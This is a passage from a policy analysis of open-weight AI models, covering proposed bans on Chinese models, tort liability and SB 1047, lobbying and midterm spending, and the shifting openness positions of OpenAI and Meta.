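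A ban on Chinese models could have hurt defenders, however, since Hugging Face relied on one of Zhipu's models to investigate its July break-in. It would also be hard to enforce because companies can keep copies of the models on their own computers, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out.

The House chairs have other reasons for limiting business use. They worry that American companies will come to depend on China, and that Chinese models may behave in ways ordinary tests miss. Barring the models from federal contract work and critical infrastructure would address these concerns where a failure would do the most damage, and would cost much less than a general ban.

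Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing any model into the American market if it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. This would protect American customers, but criminals could still download a model that had failed. CNAS rejects both a ban and inaction, and wants the government to weaken China's AI developers directly. Unlike a rule for American users, this could reduce the number of dangerous models published in the future.

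### Whether views on chips predict views on weights

A market libertarian who distrusts officials might be expected to oppose controls on both chips and weights. Stout does, and wants policymakers to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. Elsewhere the pattern is much less consistent:

| | Chips | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stout | Would drop export controls that fail | Opposes a ban |
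| Nvidia | Opposed the GAIN AI Act | Signed the July letter against premature restrictions |
| Microsoft | Supported the GAIN AI Act | Signed the July letter |
| Anthropic | Wants tighter controls | Rejects a ban but wants mandatory tests |
| Trump administration | Opposed the GAIN AI Act | Considered a ban on Chinese models |

On this evidence, opposition to chip controls is a poor guide to someone's views on weights. The Trump administration opposed the GAIN AI Act while some of its officials sought to restrict Chinese models. It is also hard to infer someone's views on chips from their opposition to a ban on open weights, since Microsoft and Anthropic both oppose a ban but support some chip limits. Five cases are too few to establish a correlation. The GAIN AI Act was also partly about which customers Nvidia should serve first. Microsoft buys many chips and would have gained from priority,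 whereas Nvidia wants to sell to as many buyers as possible.

People can also have principled reasons to treat chips and weights differently. A cyberlibertarian could accept a limit on shipping chips to a foreign army while opposing any limit on what people may publish. Someone mainly worried about risk might favor chip controls because published weights can't be recalled.

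## Who should pay when a released model does harm

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, whereas chip controls and pre-release tests apply before anyone is hurt. Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful without requiring anyone's approval. In the United States, it comes mostly from tort law, the part of state law under which people sue those who injure them.

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights. A security firm retrains the model to find software flaws, removes its refusals and publishes the new version. A criminal uses that version to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital spends $20 million on recovery, and a patient dies because surgeons have to postpone an operation. The criminal is liable but may be impossible to find or unable to pay, so the hospital and the patient's family will want to sue the firm and the developer.

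### What the victims would have to prove

Most tort cases depend on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The victims must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was careless, and caused the harm directly enough for the law to hold it liable. The security firm risks liability because it deliberately removed the refusals and could foresee that criminals would want the modified model. It would argue that security testers need such a tool.

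The developer is harder to sue. Nobel and colleagues explain that a developer who has given up control of a model can argue that other people's later choices caused the harm, and that users can remove any safeguard built into a modifiable model. The hospital also faces the economic loss doctrine, which generally blocks claims for purely financial harm, though it might reply that the damaged data was its property. The family does not face this obstacle, because it is suing over a death.

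Nobel and colleagues conclude that publishing weights may carry the least legal risk of any kind of openness, though it is the least reversible. But a developer that publishes its safety evaluations gives victims evidence that it knew about a danger. The law therefore gives developers a reason to release weights and keep their test results secret, which harms both public scrutiny and safety.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product. In principle, victims have to prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The family would have to persuade a court that a free download is a product and that easily removed refusals are a design defect. The developer would reply that the refusals worked until the security firm removed them.

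Strict liability applies to a few activities that remain dangerous no matter how careful people are. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives as examples a neighbor's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite blasting. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because its makers admit that guardrails will always be imperfect. The family would still have to prove that the model caused the death, but not that anyone was careless. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, so the hospital's financial claim would again be weaker.

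Porcaro suggests that such a rule might make the hosting company and the user "jointly and severally" liable, meaning the victims could collect the full amount from either. If the criminal had rented a hosted copy of the model, the hosting company would have to pay. If he had run it at home, there would be no hosting company to sue, and the victims would need a rule that made the developer or the security firm liable.

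A safe harbor protects people from legal claims if they meet stated conditions. The consumer group Public Knowledge (2024) proposed one for open models, based on certification and testing. Under such a rule, a developer whose model had passed the required tests could not be sued over the hospital attack, but the firm that changed the model could. Nobel and colleagues want safe harbors to cover the transparency that auditors need, which would remove developers' reason to hide test results.

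### Why market libertarians disagree

Permissionless innovation needs some way of dealing with harm once it occurs, and lawsuits are the obvious one. Judges rule on injuries that have already happened, so they don't have to predict them as licensing officials do. A market libertarian who prefers courts to regulators should therefore accept that developers sometimes have to pay.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, takes this preference for courts much further than most market libertarians. Three other scholars had argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until Congress or an agency produced proper regulation. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people.

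Other defenders of free markets would make only the wrongdoer pay. *A New Era of Prosperity*, a policy statement from the industry group American Innovators Network, asks governments to enforce existing laws, including liability laws, against malicious uses of AI and not to regulate "how AI is built". In the hospital case, that would probably mean suing only the criminal.

The best argument for sparing the developer is that someone who gives a model away cannot charge for its risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that people download a model a million times, and each download brings its user $50 of benefit and imposes $5 of expected harm on strangers. A company that sold the model could add $5 to the price to cover claims. A developer who gave it away would face $5 million in expected claims with no revenue to pay them. Strict liability would discourage the release, even though the release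 would do $45 million more good than harm.

This is a strong objection to strict liability but a weaker one to negligence, because judges can consider an activity's benefits when they decide what care was reasonable. It also applies poorly to companies that profit from open models in other ways, as Moonshot does by selling access and Nvidia by selling chips. Universities and volunteers have a better claim to protection. Nobel and colleagues warn that these groups cannot afford long lawsuits, and that a blunt rule could leave the field to large companies.

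The open-source movement customarily limits liability through licenses such as MIT, Apache and GNU, which supply software "as is" and disclaim any warranty. This is fair between a programmer who earns nothing and a user who can inspect the program and decide whether to run it. But a hospital or patient harmed by someone else's use of a model never accepted the license, so the license is a poor reason to deny them compensation.

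Developers can also compare themselves to internet platforms. Section 230, part of the 1996 telecommunications law that provoked Barlow's declaration, stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. The analogy has some force, because the developer didn't choose to attack the hospital, just as a platform doesn't choose to libel someone. However, the developer created the model's ability to hack, while a platform carries other people's words. A platform can also delete a harmful post, so it can limit the damage later. A developer who can't recall a model is less to blame for failing to act after release, but has more reason to be careful beforehand.

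### What SB 1047 required

California nearly wrote these duties into law. The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before release, developers would have had to test whether a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

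Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a poorly supervised model. The bill applied a limited test of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The hospital attack, with one death and $20 million in losses, would have been well below these thresholds.

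SB 1047 combined regulation before release with liability afterwards. It let the state attorney general sue developers for penalties and damages, and left victims' existing rights unchanged. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the model's training compute cost, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $200 million in compute to train, those limits would be $20 million and $60 million. The bill barred developers from using a contract to escape liability, so an "as is" license would not have protected them from these claims.

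Under the bill, the security firm would have become the developer of a new model, with the same duties, if it had fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, costing more than $10 million. Below that threshold, the drafters apparently meant the original developer to remain responsible, but they worded the definition badly, and read literally it left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. But when testing its model, the original developer still had to consider fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever they cost.

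The "kill switch" requirement in the final version of the bill covered only training and the copies that the developer controlled, not copies on other people's computers. Open developers could therefore have obeyed it, though critics often complained that they could not. The duty of care was a greater obstacle to open release. If a model could help cause mass casualties once someone removed its refusals, the developer might have had to keep the weights private.

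### The opposition and the veto

Several of the best-known objections were to earlier drafts of the bill. In a letter of August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would expand liability well beyond existing tort law and would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. It objected that executives would have to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury, and argued that the law already punishes people who build weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Legislators later removed the perjury wording from the compliance statement and added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

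Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) compared an open model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They supported regulation but wanted each party's duties to match its power to prevent harm. The draft bill they criticized required "reasonable assurance", which the final bill replaced with the more familiar standard of reasonable care. Their comparison is weak for dangerous abilities, because a kidnapper can write a note by hand, whereas a model might give an attacker help that is hard to get elsewhere.

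Free-market groups made the argument about control most directly. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected to holding developers liable for "actions beyond their control" and predicted that the bill would phase out open-source AI near the frontier.

Some opponents had other reasons. House Science Committee Democrats argued that the standards and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were significantly underdeveloped. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that OpenAI, which mainly sold access to closed models, also opposed the bill.

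Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller specialized models might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He mentioned neither open models nor developers' liability, so his veto is poor evidence that arguments about either one persuaded him.

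Most of these objections would apply equally to closed models, since immature standards, vague duties, legal costs and a threshold based on size are problems for any developer. The word-processor argument also covers closed models, although their developers can watch for misuse and cut off users. Only two objections depend on open release: that developers cannot control copies other people have modified, and that they earn nothing from free downloads to pay for the risks. Neither would excuse a developer who skipped a test it could have run before release.

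### State laws and federal proposals since the veto

Since the veto, states have concentrated on disclosure. California and New York passed transparency laws for the most powerful models, and in 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which added independent audits, according to the IAPP's *A Bipartisan Blockbuster Bill on AI*. These laws can help victims indirectly, because published safety plans and audits may later show whether a developer was careless.

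Some states have exempted open software from duties that its developers cannot perform. A 2025 California law required operating system providers to ask users their ages. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes how open-source groups warned that volunteer projects often have no user accounts through which to ask. Legislators revised the rule to exempt anyone who distributes software under a license that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it, and Colorado took a similar approach.

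Slater concludes that duties should depend on what each party knows and controls, and does not ask for a general exemption for open software. In the hospital case, the security firm would bear more responsibility than the developer because it removed the model's refusals. But the developer would also bear some if its own tests had shown how dangerous the model became without them.

Federal proposals differ on whether developers should be liable at all. The White House framework of March 2026 would shield developers from lawsuits and override state laws on their liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* describes a narrower shield, against state penalties for other people's unlawful use of a model. The law firm compares the shield's purpose to that of Section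 230 but says it stops short of full immunity.

By contrast, a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, would repeal Section 230 after two years, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that the June 2026 House draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would suspend state laws on model development for three years but preserve common-law remedies. The hospital could still sue for negligence. But IAPP notes that the House draft would shield the auditors, so the hospital might have no claim against one that wrongly approved the model.

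Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that on September 30, 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that people misuse. Such a rule would be hardest on open-weight developers, who cannot cut off a user's access. They would also gain the most from the White House's liability shield.

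### The Manhattan Institute's safe harbor

On October 23, 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed a safe harbor that would protect AI companies from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, but not from claims by people a model had harmed. Leading AI companies want to work together against security threats and the theft or distillation of their models. The safe harbor would let them do so if they promised to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

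The proposal is meant to solve a commercial problem. American companies release open models irregularly, so businesses cannot plan around them and often choose Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute expects regular American releases to give customers an alternative, and competition among hosting companies to keep prices close to the cost of computing.

Companies could decline the bargain, so a market libertarian might accept its tests more readily than compulsory ones. The antitrust protection is harder to defend on market grounds because it would let the leading companies coordinate. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The bargain would not help the hospital, which would still need a claim under ordinary tort law.

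### Harms too large to pay for

Ordinary damages would barely deter the company in the earlier example, which was worth $5 billion and risked causing $1 trillion in harm to earn $10 million. Weil designed his proposal for such cases. His summary of it, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, recommends strict liability, wider use of punitive damages and possibly compulsory insurance.

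Courts normally use punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would use them to make a developer pay, after a smaller accident, for the catastrophe that the same conduct could have caused. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 million but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and a one-in-four chance of causing a $100 million accident. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 billion. If the smaller accident happened, the court would divide that $1 billion by the one-in-four chance and add the resulting $4 billion to the ordinary damages. The company's expected bill would be a quarter of $4.1 billion, or about $1.03 billion, which equals the expected harm from both events. The company would therefore abandon the release.

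Developers might respond by preventing the small accidents and leaving the catastrophe just as likely, which would also remove the warnings that small accidents provide. Weil acknowledges this danger and would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of the larger one. A hospital hack might justify extra damages for the risk of a much bigger cyberattack, but probably not for the risk of a pandemic.

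Open release makes the calculation harder. Victims must identify the model, and Microsoft and its co-signatories concede that modified versions are difficult to trace. If victims could trace only one accident in five, the punitive damages in the example would have to rise from $4 billion to $20 billion, four times what the company is worth. A judge would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened, so Hayek's doubts about what officials can know would apply to courts too. Even a well-calculated award would do little to deter Moonshot if American victims could not collect it in China.

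Insurance would help cover awards that a company could not pay alone. In a 2026 talk hosted by the Berkman Klein Center, Weil proposed that developers carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. Insurers would then have a financial reason to examine models and charge more for risky ones. Weil and Arnold (2025) pointed out to California's advisers, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that this depends on developers being liable. No insurer could cover a loss of $1 trillion, so Weil relies on punitive damages for risks of that size.

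Compulsory insurance would bring back much of what market libertarians dislike about licensing, because a developer could not lawfully publish a model that no insurer would cover. Competing insurers may judge risks better than a single agency, and a developer refused by one could try another, but the developer would still need an insurer's approval before release. Volunteers with no revenue could not pay a large premium. Weil's sliding scale would spare most of them, since their models are rarely the most dangerous, but someone would have to measure each model's dangerous abilities before release.

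## What signatures, lobbying and election spending show

Companies that argue publicly about release, chips and liability also pay lobbyists and sign open letters, and their founders fund election campaigns. Spending shows how much a company or donor cares about an outcome better than a statement of principle does. However, public records seldom give the reason for the spending, and they often omit the outcome it was meant to achieve.

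### What a lobbying filing discloses

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every three months how much they spent, which issues and bills their lobbyists raised, and which chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. The law doesn't require them to say which side they took or how they divided the money among issues.

Anthropic lobbied on the GAIN AI Act in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The bill would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Anthropic probably supported it, since its public statements favor keeping powerful chips out of China. The lobbying filing doesn't confirm this, because it would have named the act in the same way if Anthropic had opposed it.

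The venture capital firm a16z listed open-source AI among its lobbying subjects that quarter. No other company does so in Axios' summaries of that quarter and the first two quarters of 2026. The firm's policy staff want lawmakers never to ban open models, so it presumably lobbied in favor of them. It is unclear how much of its $1.3 million went to open-source AI, because the same filing also covers digital assets, tax, financial technology and the annual defense bill.

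Larger companies lobby on even more subjects. Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists online child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure among the company's topics. The filing would show the same total whether Meta had devoted 2 percent of the money (about $120,000) or 30 percent (about $1.8 million) to open weights.

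Some influence involves no spending that a company has to report. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen all hold advisory roles in the Trump administration.

### Lobbying in 2026

These are the reported totals for the first half of the year, in millions of dollars:

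| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), except for Nvidia's, which the Tech Oversight Project published from Issue One's data. Anthropic spent more in these six months than in all of 2025. Its lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Much of this lobbying had little to do with open weights. In the first quarter Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and in June the Commerce Department put export controls on two of them.

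Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. The two counts apparently include different things, so the percentage increase is more informative than the dollar amount.

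Axios (2025) reported that a16z spent $650,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $790,000 in the second. The firm's spending reached $1.3 million in the third quarter. It also lobbies on cryptocurrency, so AI may account for only part of the increase. Axios' 2026 summaries give no figures for a16z.

Nvidia is the clearest example of lobbying that follows commercial interest. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that the company raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million in 2025, while export limits were costing it an estimated $50 billion in sales to China. President Trump relaxed the limits that July and lifted the ban in December. Nvidia's spending tripled only in the third quarter, which began in July, so most of the increase probably came too late to explain the first concession. Huang had also met the president several times. The episode is good evidence of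 what Nvidia wanted on chips, but not of why it supports open weights.

Lobbying is growing across the AI industry. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. Thirty-one of them came from outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies, even though the six disagree about chips and mandatory tests.

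### Who signed the July letter

The letter of July 24, 2026 is more useful here because it takes a side on open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft organized it. Huang promoted it in his first post on X, which had 63.2 million views when PPC Land reported on it. PPC Land counted 77 signatories, Willison counted 235 by August 2, and the list Microsoft has since published contains 273 names.

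Sorted by business, most of the prominent signatories would gain from wider use of open models:

- Chip sellers include Nvidia, AMD and Intel. They can sell hardware to anyone who runs a model, whoever developed it.
- Cloud and hosting companies include Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Together AI. They rent computers to people who cannot run a large model at home.
- Investors include a16z, General Catalyst and Y Combinator. Many of the start-ups they fund build products on models that other companies trained.
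- Developers of open models include Mistral, Black Forest Labs and EleutherAI. A restriction could stop them from publishing their work.
- Developers that mostly sell closed models include OpenAI and Google. Free models compete with theirs.

By far the largest group is businesses that use AI or make software for companies that use it, such as Uber, Spotify and Atlassian. They want cheap models and a choice of suppliers. A few signatories, such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, belong to the open-source tradition and have less money at stake.

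Security companies are harder to classify. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks see attacks every day, so their signatures might count as expert opinion that open models help defenders. But they also sell defenses, and demand would rise if attacks increased.

The list cannot show how opinion divides across the industry, because nobody circulated a rival letter for companies that favor restrictions. A missing name is also weak evidence that an organization favors them. The Open Source Initiative and Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' data and code, are not on the list, and neither is known for wanting restrictions. Signing also required little, since the letter doesn't commit signatories to anything about their own models.

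### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI and Google complicate the view of Axios that a company's business helps predict its stance. Both sell mostly closed models, yet both signed over the weekend after the letter appeared. (PPC Land includes them among the original 77, but its count may date from after that weekend.)

Free models compete with Google's Gemini service, but Google also rents out computers and designs its own AI chips. OpenAI has less to gain from open models. If they win, AI could become a commodity, and Axios expected that to squeeze the margins of OpenAI and Anthropic as both prepared to go public. But Axios thought restrictions could squeeze them too, by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption. OpenAI also had its own open-weight model to defend, and it could sign the letter while keeping its best models closed.

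Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Its business interests and its stated fear of biological attacks could each explain the refusal, so the refusal alone doesn't show which mattered more. Its opposition to a ban on Chinese open models is better evidence of its motives, because such a ban would have protected it from cheap competitors.

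Some people in Washington doubt that the closed laboratories' public positions match their private ones. David Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories want the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". PPC Land relays an anonymous claim, first reported by Axios, that leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months. If the claim is true, at least one company has said different things in public and in private. The source did not name a company, and it could be one that signed the letter or one that refused.

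A company's signature may not reflect the views of its employees. On July 28, four days after the letter, employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Someone could consistently support both documents, but OpenAI's signature on the letter is weak evidence of how worried its scientists are.

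### Money for the midterms

Two networks dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 congressional elections. Each included super PACs, which must disclose their donors and may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing, according to Fortune (2025). It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had each given the group's main super PAC $12.5 million by the end of 2025. Each gave another $12.5 million in early 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, also gave $12.5 million each. According to figures in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), these four people had given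 $75 million of the $75.5 million the super PAC had raised by March 31, 2026.

Public First Action, founded by two former members of Congress, one from each party, advocates stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave it $20 million on February 12, citing the risks of AI misuse and of AI systems escaping their users' control. On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. Neither gift may be used to influence any candidate's election. In May, a super PAC in the network received $1 million from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). His personal gift did not carry that restriction.

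Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The non-profit does not disclose its donors, so the public cannot see who supplied most of the money. Its co-founder Brad Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google were among the donors. Anthropic's restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for public education can free other donations for election advertising.

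Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation.

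Leading the Future also failed in the competitive general-election race where it spent the most. It spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of its other general-election spending went to safe seats, so its candidates' wins there are poor evidence that the money worked. Sam Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

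Open weights were not the main issue in these campaigns. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), the networks disagree most about whether federal rules should override state laws. Even on that question, they are closer than their rivalry suggests. Leading the Future supported the final, weaker version of the RAISE Act and opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a tougher one. Public First Action accepts that a comprehensive federal law could replace state laws.

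The donors to Leading the Future also have different interests in open weights. Andreessen and Horowitz run a firm that campaigns for open models, while Brockman helps run a company that mostly sells closed ones. They could fund the same super PAC because both wanted less state regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI companies and wealthy individuals before the midterms at more than $180 million. That figure combines money given to opposite causes, so it doesn't measure spending for or against open weights.

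### OpenAI's moves away from openness and back

OpenAI has changed position often enough to compare the dates of its moves with those of new risk evidence and new business conditions.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that encouraged its researchers to publish. Within a month, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email, which OpenAI released in 2024, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. So OpenAI planned to become less open before it had anything to sell, though its early openness was already partly a business tactic.

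In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Tracking risk requires stating a risk, looking for evidence of it and changing decisions in response, as OpenAI did here.

By the time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it had created a profit-making arm, in March 2019, and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, that July. It offered GPT-3 only as a paid service and gave these reasons: revenue would pay for research, few people could run so large a model, and a service made misuse easier to stop. There was some new evidence of risk, since people in OpenAI's tests could tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones only about 52 percent of the time. But OpenAI did not repeat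 the staged release that had worked for GPT-2. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld even the model's size, citing both competition and safety.

OpenAI's move back towards openness began with a competitor, DeepSeek, which released R1 in the same month that Altman made his remark about the wrong side of history. In March 2025 OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model. It made that decision without any finding that openness had become safer, and ran its worst-case tests of the model, gpt-oss, only afterwards, though the results could still have stopped the August release. Business conditions therefore seem to explain why OpenAI wanted to publish a model, while its assessment of risk limited what it was willing to publish.

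### Meta after 2024

In his July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that he expected open models to be safer because more people could examine them. He also gave two commercial reasons for releasing them. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away would not undercut its revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, as Meta had depended on Apple's.

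Zuckerberg was more cautious in a memo a year after the essay, saying that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. This caution was not entirely new. In an April 2024 interview, before the essay, he had said that Meta would stop publishing its models if their abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible, though he did not say which abilities would count.

Meta's AI business struggled in the year between the two statements. DeepSeek overtook its models in January 2025, and Llama 4 disappointed many developers that April. In June Meta invested more than $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Spending that much on its models gives a company more reason to keep them to itself. In his memo, Zuckerberg cited no test result or incident that had raised his estimate of the danger. On this record, the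 change in business conditions is easier to document than any change in the evidence about risk.

Meta signed the July 2026 letter anyway. The letter lets each company decide what to publish, so signing it is compatible with both of Zuckerberg's statements.

### Ten actors compared

The table below lists ten actors in this dispute. "Commercial interest" means how free release affects the actor's revenue. "Stated risk" means whether the actor has said that some models might be too dangerous to publish. "Position" means whether the actor accepts legal restrictions on releasing dangerous models.

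| Actor | Tradition claimed | Commercial interest | Stated risk | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Open source | Gains | Manageable | Opposes restrictions |
| Microsoft | Open source | Gains | Manageable | Opposes restrictions |
| a16z | Market libertarian | Gains | Manageable | Opposes restrictions |
| Hugging Face | Open source | Gains | Manageable | Opposes restrictions |
| Meta | Open source | Mixed | Some models too dangerous | Opposes restrictions |
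| Google | Open source | Mixed | Manageable | Opposes restrictions |
| OpenAI | Open source | Loses | Some models too dangerous | Opposes restrictions |
| EFF | Cyberlibertarian | None | Manageable so far | Opposes restrictions |
| Vitalik Buterin | Cyberlibertarian | None | Some models too dangerous | Accepts restrictions |
| Anthropic | None | Loses | Some models too dangerous | Accepts restrictions |

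Several entries simplify complicated positions. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it does not gain from every open model. In its letter, Microsoft calls the risks of open weights "real and distinct" but treats them as manageable. Nvidia accepts that people can misuse open models but says the risks are "not unique to open systems". EFF has conceded that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited rules. OpenAI and Meta have said they would hold back a dangerous model themselves, which is different from asking for a law.

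Each of the first three columns gives a separate prediction about whether an actor will oppose or accept restrictions. An actor should oppose them if it claims one of the three traditions and accept them if it claims none. It should also oppose them if it gains from free release and accept them if it loses, but there is no prediction if its interests are mixed or it has none. Finally, it should oppose them if it considers the risk manageable and accept them if it thinks some models are too dangerous to publish.

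| Predictor | Right | Wrong | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition claimed | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Commercial interest | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Stated risk | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Tradition has the best score, but the margin means very little because eight of the ten actors oppose restrictions. Someone who guessed "opposes" every time would also be right eight times.

The comparison also unfairly favors tradition, because it uses the same evidence twice. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a letter that praises the open-source tradition, and their signatures are counted both as claiming that tradition and as evidence of their position. Without these three, tradition and stated risk each correctly predict six of the remaining seven positions. Commercial interest correctly predicts four and gives no prediction for the other three.

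The scores also depend on the coder's judgment. Commercial interest predicts seven positions correctly and one incorrectly if Meta and Google are coded as companies that gain from free release, but five correctly and three incorrectly if they are coded as companies that lose from it. Either choice is defensible, so a coder who has already seen the positions can choose whichever gives the result they prefer. The ten actors were chosen because their views are well documented, and adding two more safety organizations or two more chipmakers would change every total.

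For most of the actors, self-interest and belief favor the same position, so the position does not show which one motivates them. Nvidia would support open weights whether it cared only about selling chips or sincerely thought that openness helped defenders. Companies' statements about risk are similarly weak evidence of what they believe, because a company that opposes a rule has a strong incentive to describe the danger as manageable.

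Three of the ten are more informative than the rest. Buterin shares the cypherpunks' distrust of central power but would accept restrictions because he thinks the danger is grave, so his view of the risk predicts his position better than the tradition does. EFF opposes restrictions although it has no product to sell, which suggests that a group can hold that view without a commercial interest. OpenAI signed the letter although free models compete with its own, which counts against a simple commercial explanation, though signing required little of it.

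## What surveys of founders, researchers, developers and the public show

Companies write their public statements with customers, investors and regulators in mind. People answer surveys in private, and researchers can ask them about industries where they have no money at stake. Surveys can therefore help researchers separate belief from self-interest, which is rarely possible with signatures and lobbying records.

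### Founders' politics in 2017

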